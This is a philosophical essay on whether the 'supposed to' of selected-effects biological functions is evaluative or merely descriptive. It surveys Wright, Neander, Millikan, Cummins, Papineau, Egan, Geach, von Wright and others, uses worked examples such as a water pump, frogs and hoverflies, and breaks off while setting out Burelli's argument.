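# Are the norms of etiological functions evaluative or merely descriptive?

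## What a selected-effects function is and what "normative" can mean

A heart is supposed to pump blood, and this is still its function when disease has left it too weak to do so. Philosophers of biology say that an item malfunctions when it has a function but cannot perform it. A kneecap cannot pump blood either, but nothing is wrong with it, because pumping was never its function.

Etiological theories of function (from the Greek for "cause") account for the difference by tying a thing's function to the causal history that explains why it is there. According to the main one, the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of that trait. Hearts exist today, including ones that do not work, because past hearts pumped blood and so helped the animals that had them leave more descendants.

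People also use "supposed to" for duties and for standards that make a thing good or bad. It is not obvious that a history of reproduction could supply either. The question is whether the "supposed to" of functions marks something good, gives anyone a reason to act, or only describes a fact about past causes. Philosophers often frame this as whether functions are "normative", a word with several meanings.

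### From Wright's analysis to Neander's

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Both are regular effects, but only pumping blood is its function. An account of function has to separate the two, just as it has to separate what noses are for from their usefulness in holding up glasses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists this distinction among three things philosophers usually want from such an account, though not everyone accepts the list. They also want functions to explain something, though they disagree about what, and they want the account to allow for malfunction.

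Larry Wright offered a very short analysis in 1973 and again in 1976. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- X is there because it does Z;
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood circulates because hearts are there. Hearts are not there because they thump, so thumping is not their function. Wright wanted the formula to fit artefacts as well as organs, and to be usable by creationists as well as Darwinians, so he did not specify what kind of history the "because" refers to. He also meant "does" to be tenseless, covering what X does, did or will do.

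A diseased heart that circulates nothing does not have circulation as a consequence of its being there, so Wright's formula, read strictly, implies that it has no function. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Karen Neander traces the difficulty to the clause about consequences, which she says makes it unclear how malfunction is possible at all. The clause about why X is there has a similar problem. A heart malformed from birth has never pumped and never will, so even a tenseless "does" is false of it. One could reply that X stands for hearts in general, which do pump, but Wright's formula contains nothing that connects this fact to the particular heart that cannot pump.

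The formula also counts some effects as functions when they are not. If a man grips a live pole and the current keeps his hand from opening, his grip is there because it lets current through him, so the formula makes letting current through him the function of his grip. Wright accepted this counterexample in 2010 and proposed instead a "virtue etiology", on which the consequence must also be a virtue of some kind.

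Other etiological theorists dropped the clause about consequences and named selection as the history that matters. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defended the view in this form. Her definition is for functions in physiology. A part X of an organism O has the function of doing whatever meets three conditions:

- items of X's type did it in the past;
- by doing it, they contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction together with its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are);
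- that effect caused natural selection to select the genotype of which X is an expression.

The definition does not require X itself to do anything. A diseased heart has the function of pumping because other hearts pumped, which is how the definition allows for malfunction.

It does so only if the diseased heart is of the same type as the hearts that pumped. If a heart is by definition something that pumps blood, then the diseased one is not a heart, so it cannot be a malfunctioning heart. Paul Davies pressed this objection against selected-effects theories in 2001. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg answered a related worry in 2012 by sorting traits by descent. They trace the lineage that connects ancestral traits to present ones through inheritance, then divide it wherever selection for a given effect started or stopped. The diseased heart belongs by inheritance to a stretch of lineage in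 which selection favoured pumping, whatever it can now do. Ema Sullivan-Bissett meets Davies's objection by adding a condition on the trait's structure. Either answer seems good enough for the ordinary case of an organ that grew in the usual way and then failed.

Counting only recent selection, as Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith did in the 1990s, also distinguishes malfunction from having no function. Selection favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight, but that selection stopped long ago, so an emu that cannot fly has nothing wrong with its wings, whereas a pigeon that cannot fly does. Some critics still object that the theory is too vague about when a trait gains or loses a function.

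Ruth Millikan reaches a similar result with a theory of "proper functions" that also covers artefacts, words and learned behaviour. Very roughly, as Millikan (1989) puts it in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and it exists because they performed it. A heart can therefore have the function of pumping blood even if it cannot pump. A further clause covers items that get their functions from the devices that produce them. Millikan accepts a consequence that many people find hard to believe. If a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person were assembled by cosmic accident, the thing in its chest would pump blood perfectly well but have no proper function, because it would not be a copy of anything.

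Millikan and Neander disagree about what such a definition is for, and this affects how much can be inferred from the words "supposed to". Critics had objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century knowing nothing of natural selection, so selection can hardly be part of the concept. Millikan replies that her definition describes what underlies the cases people already pick out, as the chemist's definition of water as H2O does, and is not an analysis of a concept. Neander thinks conceptual analysis is appropriate here, provided the concept is the one biologists use. On Millikan's approach in particular, the fact that "supposed to" sounds evaluative to ordinary speakers would prove little, because a feature people use to recognise a thing, such as the colour of gold, need not be part of what the thing is.

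### Functions that cannot malfunction

The main alternative leaves history out altogether. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that scientists cite functions in order to explain what a larger system can do. They have no use for them in explaining why a part is there. A circulatory system can carry oxygen and food around the body. To explain how, a physiologist breaks that capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts, and one of these is the heart's capacity to pump. On Cummins's definition, the function of x in a system s is to do a certain thing, relative to some analysis of a capacity of s, just in case x is capable of doing that thing in s and the analysis adequately explains the capacity of s partly by appeal to this. Philosophers now call these causal-role functions. (Cummins's paper also contains the phrase "selected-effects theories", but he means theories that single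 out certain effects of a part as its functions. The phrase there has nothing to do with natural selection.)

The definition requires x to be capable of the thing, so an item that cannot do something does not have the causal-role function of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its chambers. If the heart cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life, then on Cummins's account it lacks that function. Cummins does not regard this as a defect in his account, because he denies that a theory of function must allow for malfunction. Davies and Arno Wouters also doubt that malfunction matters much to how biologists assign functions. In a footnote, Cummins allows that someone with a designer's intentions in mind may properly say that a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it cannot prevent any. He sets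 such talk aside as foreign to the functional analysis that scientists do.

Causal-role functions also do not depend on whether the outcome is welcome, so an analyst can work out what a part contributes to a disease or to death as readily as what it contributes to health. Some commentators like this feature of the approach, while others think it departs too far from standard biological practice.

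Millikan thinks Cummins has described something real, but in a different sense of "function". In the water cycle, clouds function as producers of rain, and an analysis of how soil stays moist will mention them, but clouds are not for anything. Conversely, a can opener that will not open cans does not function as a can opener, although opening cans is its function. If she is right, both accounts can be correct, and several philosophers now hold that biology uses both notions. The puzzle about "supposed to" arises only for selected-effects functions. If an item is unable to do something, doing it is not its causal-role function, so there is no failure that could be called bad.

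### One selection history, fact by fact

The theory of selected effects is easier to assess with a complete example. A hypothetical large population of single-celled organisms lives in fresh water, which constantly seeps into the cells and can burst them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the organisms are haploid, meaning that each carries one copy of each gene. One cell in a hundred carries a gene variant that builds a small pump that expels water. Carriers leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 the others leave, and all offspring resemble their parents.

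Let *p* be the carriers' share of the population. One generation later the share is

*p*′ = 1.1*p* / (1.1*p* + (1 − *p*)).

The odds, meaning the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, follow a simpler rule:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = 1.1 × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Each generation multiplies the odds by 1.1. The odds start at 1 to 99 (a 1% share) and must reach 99 to 1 (a 99% share), so they have to grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1, or about 96.4, generations. The variant therefore goes from 1% to 99% in 97 generations, passing 50% in the 49th.

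Now suppose that in a later generation one carrier grows a pump that jams. The pump is supposed to expel water and does not. Here is everything that is true in the story:

1. Earlier pumps of this type expelled water.
2. Because they did, carriers left 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that the others left.
3. Offspring inherited the variant from their parents.
4. Carriers went from 1% of the population to 99%.
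5. The jammed pump comes from the same variant, by descent from those carriers.
6. The jammed pump expels no water.

None of these facts is, by itself, the "supposed to". If the pumps also make a faint click, then clicking rose from 1% to 99% along the same curve, yet no pump is supposed to click. Chance alone could in principle have produced the same rise without giving the pumps a function. The offspring ratio only compares two numbers, and a cell that leaves 1.0 offspring has broken no rule. The jammed pump expels no water, but it also gives off no light, and nobody thinks it defective for that.

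On the selected-effects view, the pump has its function because earlier pumps expelled water, doing so caused the difference in offspring that spread the variant, and this pump descends from them. If this pump expels no water, it malfunctions, and no further fact is needed. Anyone who thinks "supposed to" involves more than these facts has to say what else it involves and where that comes from, while anyone who thinks it involves nothing more has to explain why a summary of a pump's ancestry should be described in those terms.

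Cummins would object to one use of this history, because he denies that selection explains why any particular organism has the parts it has. A cell has its pump because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one, and the plan would have produced the pump whether or not it was useful. Selection can remove plans from the population but cannot alter them. His evidence is the contractile vacuole, a real organelle that expels excess water from freshwater protozoans. Marine protozoans have it too, although they have no excess water to expel, and Cummins thinks the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. On his view, 97 generations of selection explain why nearly all the cells in the example are carriers, but not why this cell is one. Defenders of selected effects disagree about whether selection only filters variations that arise independently or also helps to produce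 them. If Cummins is right, the theory explains less about why traits are there than it claims to. That does not obviously prevent it from assigning functions, since Neander's definition requires only that past performance caused selection of the genotype, as it did in the example.

### Four things "normative" may mean

In 1991 Neander argued that biology needs a "normative" notion of proper function. In her later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she explains that she and her allies usually mean only that the notion leaves room for malfunction. She notes that other philosophers reserve "normative" for statements that entail an "ought" without further premises, and that function statements may well not be normative in that sense. Other meanings fall between these two, and one example is enough to distinguish them all. A woman waiting for a transplant has a failing heart that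 pumps too little blood for her to climb a flight of stairs.

First, a norm may be a descriptive standard, which actual cases can depart from but which implies nothing about value. Average rainfall is such a standard, and a dry year falls below it without being a bad example of a year. The woman's heart departs from the behaviour that led selection to favour earlier hearts. Someone can accept this and still deny that her heart is therefore bad, arguing that "bad" expresses an appraisal and the history contains only causes.

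A norm may instead concern goodness of a kind, as in "a good knife" or "a good heart". A thing is good in this sense if it meets the standard set by its kind, or by what the kind is for. By this standard the woman has a bad heart, but this doesn't imply that its failure is bad for anything. After surgeons replace it, the old heart is still a bad heart. Its inability to pump no longer harms her, and it harms the heart itself only if things can go well or badly for a heart.

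Whether something is good or bad is a separate question, and any answer must specify for whom or what. The heart's failure was plainly bad for the woman before the operation, and we can say so without any theory of function. An effect can also be beneficial without being a function. Cummins points out that adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, which is good for them but is not a function of secreting adrenalin. So even if the heart's failure is bad for the woman, it may be bad because the heart has missed its functional standard or because she needs her blood to circulate.

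Finally, a norm may by itself give someone a reason to act. If no donor can be found and no treatment would help, the heart's failure is just as bad for the woman, but nobody has a reason to repair the heart, because nobody can. This step is more open to dispute than the others, since some people hold that whatever is bad for a person gives everyone who is able to help a reason to do so. Even on that view, the reason seems to come from what the failure does to her. A separate argument would be needed to show that the function itself supplies a reason, one that would hold even if pumping did her no good.

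"Supposed to" fits all four of these senses, so it is easy to start by defending one and end up asserting another. The four main positions disagree about whether selection history can support more than a descriptive standard. Millikan, and Neander in her later writing, hold that the norms of function are descriptive standards, which record what past items did and carry no value. Others hold that a function sets a standard of good and bad, so that a heart that cannot pump is for that reason a bad heart. A third group holds that the history contains no norms, and that the "supposed to" comes from the people who observe and classify hearts. The fourth position is that value is part of what it is to have a function, and that selection history alone cannot supply it.

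## The view that function norms are standards without value

Millikan often calls proper functions normative, but she denies that an item which fails to perform its function is bad, or that it ought to do better. Some readers have taken her to mean one or the other. In *Biofunctions* she explains that she coined the term "proper function" and took "proper" in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", which also survives in "property". A rock on a desk may function as a paperweight, but holding down paper is not its own function. She admits that the ordinary phrase "functioning properly" tends to sound evaluative, which may explain some of the misreading.

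"Supposed to" is also a technical term for Millikan. *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, the 1984 book that introduced her theory, defines the phrase in terms that a natural scientist could accept and lists it in the glossary. In that book, to say that a heart is supposed to pump is to say something about its ancestry.

She writes that "normative terms are not always evaluative". She also uses them for descriptive standards, such as averages and regularities. Someone who looks at the western sky and says that it ought to be sunny tomorrow means that sun usually follows such a sky, not that the weather has a duty. If it rains, the day has only departed from that pattern.

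### Neither an average nor a regularity

Millikan adds that proper functions are not averages or regularities either. The example in *Naturalizing Intentionality* is protective colouring. In many small animals its function is to keep predators from seeing and eating them, yet predators eat most of these animals anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose that predators eat 900 of every 1,000 camouflaged mice before they can breed, and 950 of every 1,000 conspicuous ones. Camouflage then fails nine times out of ten, but 100 camouflaged mice live to breed for every 50 conspicuous ones, so camouflage spreads, and does so because it hides mice. If the usual outcome were the standard, the colouring would be supposed to get mice eaten. Millikan (1995) makes the same point about the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

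Averages can also change when functions do not. In her 1989 defence of proper functions, Millikan imagines a mouse called Amos and asks what the "normal conditions" are for judging his behaviour. If they are the conditions mice are in on average, then throwing every other mouse into outer space would change what is normal for Amos, and his main disposition under normal conditions would be to explode. They also can't be the conditions in which Amos would do best, because a mouse does best in a world without cats. She thinks they are the conditions in which earlier mice lived when their dispositions helped them survive. Rejecting "best" matters because an optimum would have been an obvious place for value to enter the theory.

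A standard also has to apply to items that miss it. Millikan's definition has a clause for malformed items, which covers mispronounced words as well as hearts that cannot pump. If a child trying to say "sin" makes a sound more like "thin", she has mispronounced "sin" rather than correctly pronounced "thin", because "sin" is the word she was copying.

An item can also fail to perform its function when nothing is wrong with it. A sound eye sees nothing in a dark cave because the cave lacks the light that helped ancestral eyes to see, though the eye itself is as it should be by the standard of its ancestors. Whether the fault lies in the item or in its surroundings, Millikan's norm amounts to a comparison between what the item does and what its ancestors did that helped bring it into existence. One can make that comparison without knowing whether anyone is better or worse off.

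Millikan (2005) extends this treatment to language. She opposes the assumption that prescriptive rules govern language and compares its regularities to norms that emerge from natural selection. Speakers keep using the imperative, for instance, because hearers comply often enough for both sides to gain, so getting hearers to comply is a function of imperatives. But on her view no rule requires hearers to comply, just as no rules govern the mating displays of peacocks.

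### Neander and Garson on the word "normative"

Neander used the phrase "evaluative standard" in 1999, but in her later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry she describes functional norms as descriptive. She has in mind David Hume's warning against deriving statements about what ought to be from statements about what is. If functional norms were prescriptions, deriving them from facts about selection would go against that warning. Neander reports that philosophers who explain mental content through functions avoid this problem by placing the norms of both function and content on the "is" side of the divide. She refers to Pierre Jacob for a discussion of what follows from function statements.

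She also does not insist on the word "normative". She is unsure whether functions are *genuinely* normative, because it is unclear what genuine normativity requires. But she points out that talk of purely descriptive norms, such as statistical norms, is well established.

In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) settles the question by definition. He uses "normative" in what he calls a deflationary sense, to mean only that a trait with a function can fail to perform it. Since a trait's function depends on its history, he compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock. Two people are siblings because of how they came to exist, regardless of what they can do now.

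Garson denies that function norms involve value, but he regards functions as real features of the world. In his view, whether an effect is a function, a side effect or a malfunction does not depend on anyone's interests or values. He thinks much of biomedicine would be incoherent if body parts could not literally malfunction. He also sees a practical advantage for theories that require a disorder to involve a dysfunction. If the facts determine what counts as a dysfunction, society cannot turn a condition into a disorder merely by disliking it.

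### From a frog's function to a frog's mistake

Millikan and Neander were interested in functions largely because they wanted a theory of mental representation. Their approach, teleosemantics, explains what mental states are about in terms of the functions of those states, or of the systems that produce or use them. Any such theory has to allow for misrepresentation. In Neander's example, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. This is a misrepresentation because the content of the representation is *cat*, but its target, the thing it is aimed at on this occasion, is paper. If the content were whatever causes the representation, it would be *cat or crumpled paper*, and there would be no mistake.

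Functions help explain representation because what something is for can differ from what it does, but they are not sufficient. A stomach has the function of digesting food and may fail to do so, yet as Millikan observes, stomachs are not about anything. She therefore adds a requirement for states that represent facts. If earlier states of a type enabled the mechanisms that used them to perform their functions because each state corresponded to a certain condition in the world, then states of that type represent that condition.

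Frogs snap at small things that cross their field of view, and in a frog's natural surroundings these are often enough flies. Suppose someone flicks a small dark pellet past a frog, and the frog snaps at it. Millikan's account can be applied to the case like this:

1. In earlier frogs, a certain brain state occurred when something small and dark moved across the retina, and it triggered a snap of the tongue at the corresponding place.
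2. Some of those snaps put food in the frogs' stomachs, and as a result frogs with this mechanism left more descendants. Getting food is therefore a function of the mechanism.
3. The snaps that got food did so because there was food at the place corresponding to the brain state.
4. The brain state therefore represents food at that place.
5. The pellet produces a brain state of this type in today's frog.
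6. There is a pellet at the corresponding place and no food.
7. Today's brain state therefore misrepresents what is there.

The premises describe what happened to earlier frogs and what is happening to this one. The conclusion follows from these premises and Millikan's definitions of function and representation. The argument does not depend on the claim that food is good for frogs, or that this frog ought not to have snapped.

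The second step needs only the fact that what went into the frogs' stomachs helped them leave descendants, so the word "food" doesn't bring in value, even though food is what nourishes. Accuracy and benefit also don't always go together. If the pellet contains a drug that kills the frog's parasites, snapping at it benefits the frog, although the brain state still misrepresents the pellet as food. If the frog snaps at a real fly on an angler's hook, it has represented its target correctly but is badly harmed.

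Teleosemanticists disagree about the fourth step. Neander argued that the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. If so, the frog that snaps at the pellet makes no mistake, because the pellet is a small, dark, moving thing. An example of misrepresentation would then have to be a different case, such as a nerve fault that sets off the brain state when nothing has passed. This makes the pellet a less secure example than it looks, but the two sides can argue about it from the workings of the frog's visual system and the history of its snapping, without needing a premise about what is good for frogs.

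### Truth and the value people place on it

David Papineau, who also defends teleosemantics, takes truth to be a descriptive property, like the speed of a car, in his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999). Some people want a fast car, and speed may sometimes matter morally, but neither fact is part of what speed is. Calling a representation false may still sound like a criticism, since people commonly say that one ought to believe what is true. Papineau accepts that there are norms of judgement, by which he means true statements about how people ought to form their beliefs. But he thinks truth bears on how a person ought to judge only when it has moral value in the situation or someone wants it.

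Papineau describes people who would rather not have the truth. An elderly man realises that learning his real chance of developing cancer would probably upset him, so he arranges to avoid the evidence. A youth learns that people with an inflated view of their own worth tend to be happier and more successful, so he looks for evidence that flatters him. Neither is doing what it takes to get true beliefs on these subjects, but neither wants them. Papineau doesn't think it obvious that either is doing anything wrong, though both would be if merely having a belief placed a person under a norm of truth. Readers who think the old man does go wrong would still have to show that his fault is neglecting truth as such, and not neglecting his health or the people who depend on him.

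The account leaves a puzzle about how wanting something can produce an "ought". Papineau had once assumed that if you want your car to go fast, and tuning it is necessary for that, it follows that you ought to tune it. The philosopher John Broome persuaded him that only the whole conditional holds, that you ought to tune the car if you want it to go fast. Even if you do want it to go fast, you cannot infer from this conditional that you ought to tune it. Papineau concedes that this conditional "ought" needs explaining, as moral value does, but he denies that either is a special problem about belief or one that only naturalists face.

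Papineau, more bluntly than Millikan, denies that the biological facts contain real norms, because he thinks a norm must involve some prescription. He says natural selection has arguably designed his knuckles for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone. He counts Millikan among those who think their theories contain real norms, citing *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan 1990). But the "normative element" she sets out to explain there is a standard from which the facts, or a person's dispositions, can diverge. Papineau could accept such a standard and still deny that he ought to hit anyone, so on this point they seem to disagree mainly about how to use the word "norm".

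The 1990 paper may have encouraged his reading, because it tries to answer a question that sounds prescriptive. Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, had asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". He wanted a fact that determines what the person *should* answer, whatever she is disposed to answer. If his "should" is a prescription, a descriptive standard does not fully answer his question. One could combine Millikan's view with Papineau's and reply that the speaker's history determines which answer is correct, and that she should give that answer because she wants to answer correctly.

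*Norms of Intentionality* defends the position that Papineau rejects, that content involves real norms. It compares beliefs with maps. A map is correct if the town has the features drawn on it, and the paper treats this correctness as a genuine norm, in that there ought, in some sense, to be a resemblance between map and town. But this "ought" doesn't guide anyone. Neither maps nor beliefs can follow instructions, so the paper also drops the principle that "ought" implies "can" for norms of this kind. An "ought" that nobody has to follow, and that can apply to something incapable of complying, is hard to tell apart from Millikan's standard. The paper maintains that there is a difference, since correctness is more than a way of sorting beliefs into true and false, but the argument about the frog, at least, did not need this stronger "ought". The paper also aims only to defend its position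 against objections, not to establish that it is right.

### Egan's doubt about cognitive science

Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* raises the worry that a theory of representation might need no values and still be of no use to the scientists who study minds. The paper is a reply to Neander's 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, in which Neander argued that the explanations cognitive scientists already give support teleosemantics. Physiologists rely on a notion of normal function when they distinguish a healthy immune system from a malfunctioning one, and she claimed that researchers who treat cognition as information processing rely on the same notion.

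Egan thinks they do not. She says such researchers begin with something an animal does well, propose that its brain computes a certain mathematical function, and then explain how computing that function produces success in the animal's normal surroundings. According to David Marr's theory of vision, people detect edges by a calculation that smooths the pattern of light on the retina and finds where it changes sharply. According to another theory, a desert ant finds its way home by calculating its distance and direction from the nest. The evolutionary history of the eye or the ant plays no part in these theories.

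They still allow for error, as her example of an adding device shows. A theorist maps the device's physical states to numbers. If the device enters the states for 57 and 43 and then the state for 100, it has added correctly, but if it then enters the state for 99, it has made a mistake. A badly damaged device may end up in a state to which the mapping assigns no number, in which case it malfunctions. The mathematical function and the mapping together supply the whole standard.

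Egan makes a similar case about toads, which turn towards long, thin shapes moving in the direction of their length, as worms do. Neuroscientists have linked this response to midbrain cells called T5-2 cells. To explain how toads recognise prey, researchers have to find these cells and work out what makes them fire. They can say what selection favoured the cells for only after that, when the explanation of how toads recognise prey is essentially complete. Egan accepts that selection probably shaped these cells, and that one can say they misrepresent when something other than a worm-like shape sets them off. But she regards talk of representation as a convenient gloss on the causal explanation.

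If Egan is right, Neander loses an argument from scientific practice. This matters less for Millikan, because she never offered her definition as an account of how scientists talk. Egan's alternative doesn't suggest that the norms of cognition involve value, since the answer 99 is a mistake relative to a function and a mapping, whether or not anyone cares about it. But the device would have made no mistake if it had been computing a function that gives 99 for this pair and agrees with addition everywhere else. Egan can reply that a theorist chooses the function to explain a particular capacity, such as success at adding. On that reply, the standard depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

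### Why this yardstick and not another

Millikan's broad use of "norm" has the same problem. If any measure from which things can depart is a norm, then norms are easy to come by. One could measure a heart against a metronome, or fault the jammed pump described earlier for giving off no light.

Millikan holds that a defective item falls under a norm because of its history. Resemblance to things that work is not enough, because a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. The present pump exists partly because earlier pumps expelled water, and giving off light plays no part in that explanation. The standard therefore belongs to the pump, and an observer can discover it or get it wrong.

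Her washing machine example in *Biofunctions* shows what happens without such a history. To analyse the machine in Cummins's way, someone must first choose a capacity to explain, such as cleaning clothes or rattling the dishes in the cupboard. They must also decide which conditions and inputs to allow. Nothing about the machine, considered as a lump of matter, determines these choices. *Norms of Intentionality* illustrates the same point with two drawings. Joe draws a map of a city from memory, while José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing it. By coincidence, the two sheets are identical, molecule for molecule. Where they differ from the city, Joe's map is mistaken, while José's plan proposes a change. Different standards apply to the sheets because of how each was made.

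Kripke's version of the problem is harder. He defines a rule called "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has conformed to both rules, so her past answers do not show which she was following.

Millikan's example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after passing females, as well as after pebbles and distant birds. He turns and accelerates along a line that should intercept his target, rather than flying straight at it. If angles to the right count as positive, his turn equals the angle of the target's image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180°. For a female who appears straight ahead and crosses to the right at 600° per second, this gives 0 − 60 + 180, a turn of 120° to the right. The rule works because females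 are all about the same size, so he first detects them at roughly 0.7 metres, and because they fly at a standard speed of about 8 metres per second and his own acceleration is steady.

The fly very probably does not have this rule in mind in any form. Past hoverflies also conformed to any number of other rules, including one that is the same until the year 2100 and then requires the opposite turn. Millikan distinguishes merely coinciding with a rule from having a biological purpose to conform to it. The fly's mechanism spread partly because it made males conform to the interception rule, which brought them to females. One can extend this distinction to exclude the rule about 2100, because its extra clause contributed nothing to any past success. The geometry of two moving flies explains why the turn worked, and that geometry does not involve the date. Every scientific explanation has rivals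 that add an idle clause about dates, so a sceptic who asks why the geometrical explanation is better raises no special problem for functions.

A case Garson discusses shows that helping to explain why something exists cannot be sufficient for a function norm. Waves wear away the softer rocks on a beach and leave the harder ones. A rock's hardness explains why it is still there, but if it erodes after all, nobody thinks it has malfunctioned. Cycles raise a similar difficulty, since each stage of the water cycle helps bring about the next round.

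Millikan's theory excludes both rocks and the stages of a cycle. Rocks fail her copying requirement because they are not copies of earlier rocks. She also requires that the lineage of copies survived because a trait distinguishing its members from others was correlated with a certain effect, which rules out the stages of a cycle. Garson wants to drop the copying requirement because he thinks neurons can acquire functions without reproducing, when they outlast other neurons because of what they do. His theory instead requires selection within a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Rocks that wear away independently do not meet this condition. He reports that several critics consider his appeal to populations arbitrary or unsuited to its purpose.

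The etiological theory involves some choice, because philosophers adjust its conditions so that hearts have functions and rocks don't. They choose which kind of history confers functions in general, and the facts then determine what any particular heart is for. People who think that functions involve value can exclude rocks more simply, because if nothing is good or bad for a rock, withstanding the waves cannot be what its hardness is for. Millikan and Garson cannot use that explanation, so they have to rely on copying or populations to exclude rocks.

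## The view that a function sets a standard of good and bad

People call a diseased heart a bad heart, as well as saying that it fails to pump. Some philosophers take this literally. They think that an item with a function is good of its kind if it performs the function well and bad if it does not, so a statement of what hearts are for implies what a good heart would be. To defend this view, they have to explain how "good" can apply to a thing because of what it is for, and they can begin with an observation about the grammar of the word.

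### How "good" depends on the noun

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach distinguishes predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive ones, such as "good". Someone might see from far off that an object is red, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they have established that it is a red car. But two people could not establish that something is a good car by one finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car. "Big" is also attributive, because a flea is an animal but a big flea is not a big animal.

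Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Normativity* (2008), gives a short proof of the point. Suppose that being a good tennis player were the same as being good and being a tennis player. Then a good tennis player who also plays chess would be good and a chess player, and therefore a good chess player. But he may play chess badly, so the supposition is false. Thomson concludes that there is no property of goodness that all good things share. Someone who calls a thing good means that it is good in some respect, and hearers can tell from the context which respect is meant.

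Thomson thinks that for many kinds, what it is to be a member settles what a good member is. Anyone who knows what a toaster is can work out what a good toaster does. She says the same of physicians, tigers and beefsteak tomatoes. She does not count beefsteak tomatoes as a kind with a function, so on her view a kind can set a standard without having a function. Pebbles seem to be different, because nobody can say what a good pebble would be until someone wants a pebble for something.

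Thomson classifies the judgement "that is a good toaster" as both normative and evaluative. She distinguishes such judgements from what she calls directives, such as "he ought to move his rook". On her classification, a doctor who calls a heart good evaluates it without saying that anyone ought to do anything.

Geach extends his point to organs, such as good eyes and good stomachs. He also argues that someone who does not know what hygrometers are for (they measure humidity) does not really know what "hygrometer" means, and so does not know what "good hygrometer" means. The same could be true of hearts if what selection favoured is part of what makes something a heart. Neander and Rosenberg's way of sorting traits roughly implies this, because it divides lineages where selection for an effect started or stopped. A selected-effects theorist who accepts their approach can say that the meaning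 of "heart" supplies the standard for a good heart.

But Geach is hard to cite in support of a contrast between evaluation and description, because he held that "good" primarily describes. He was arguing against philosophers at Oxford who thought that to call a book good was mainly to recommend it. A newspaper reporting that a cricketer batted on a good wicket is not urging its readers to choose one like it, and someone who calls a man a good burglar is not commending him. Geach says that calling a thing a good A influences someone's choice only if that person happens to want an A.

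If he is right, one statement can both describe a stomach and evaluate it. Millikan therefore can't show that functional norms are merely descriptive just by pointing out that facts about ancestry are descriptive. The fact that people call hearts good doesn't settle the question either, so her opponents have to show that this evaluation adds something to the facts about what the heart does and what its ancestors did.

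### Von Wright on good hearts

Georg Henrik von Wright gave the goodness of organs its own category, medical goodness, in a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). A good knife serves people's purposes well, whereas a heart's function, as von Wright explains in *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, is something the heart itself does, not a use anyone makes of it. Good organs also differ from good dancers or carpenters, whose skills come largely from training. And while a good dancer is good at dancing, people do not ordinarily say that a good heart is good at pumping or that good eyes are good at seeing.

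One quick defense of the evaluative view starts from Thomson's claim, in *On Some Ways in Which a Thing Can Be Good*, that everything good at doing something is good in a way. If hearts can be good at pumping, then they can be good in a way. Von Wright's remark about usage does little to undermine this defense, since a physiologist who said that a camel's kidneys are good at conserving water would not be misusing English.

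Von Wright's explanation of why organs are bad causes more difficulty. In his example, a man feels tired and uncomfortable whenever he climbs stairs, because his heart cannot cope with the effort. It is a fact about the man's body that his heart causes the discomfort, but von Wright thinks it is a matter of logic that such effects make it a bad heart, because the badness of an organ consists in the harm it causes or is likely to cause. The harm may be pain or frustrated wants. Eyes that see everything normal eyes see, but hurt to use, are not normal eyes. And if people lived in such a way that forgetting was altogether good for them, they would call a memory good where we would call it bad.

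Because this account starts with harm, "good" means something weaker for organs than for tools. A heart is good if nothing is wrong with it, whereas a knife can be able to cut meat without being a good carving knife.

Von Wright considers an organ that performs far below normal but causes no pain and doesn't stop its owner from doing anything he wants to do. He is unsure whether it is bad. He thinks that if people call it bad, they do so only because such an organ would frustrate wants that most people have. He could say something similar about a diseased heart that surgeons have removed. It no longer harms anyone, but a heart in that state would normally harm whoever had it.

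Von Wright therefore supports the claim that "a good heart" evaluates the heart, but on his account the standard comes from the good of the person. David Wiggins (2009) builds on von Wright's suggestion that the central case of something good is a being's faring well, and uses it to explain the goodness of both instruments and organs. Someone who thinks the selected function sets the standard by itself needs an argument that does not rely on anyone's welfare.

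### Burelli's argument

Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, offers such an argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. A thing's function is the effect that explains why things of its type exist. Microwave ovens exist because they heat food, and hearts exist because pumping blood helped them spread.
2. An item that cannot perform its function still has it. A microwave that has never worked is for heating food, and so is one in which somebody keeps socks. A killer who shoots a man in the heart stops it from pumping but does not change its function.
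3. A function therefore supplies a standard that an item can meet or miss.
4. An item that performs its function well is a good one, and an item that fails to is a bad one.
5. This standard does not depend on morality and may conflict with it.

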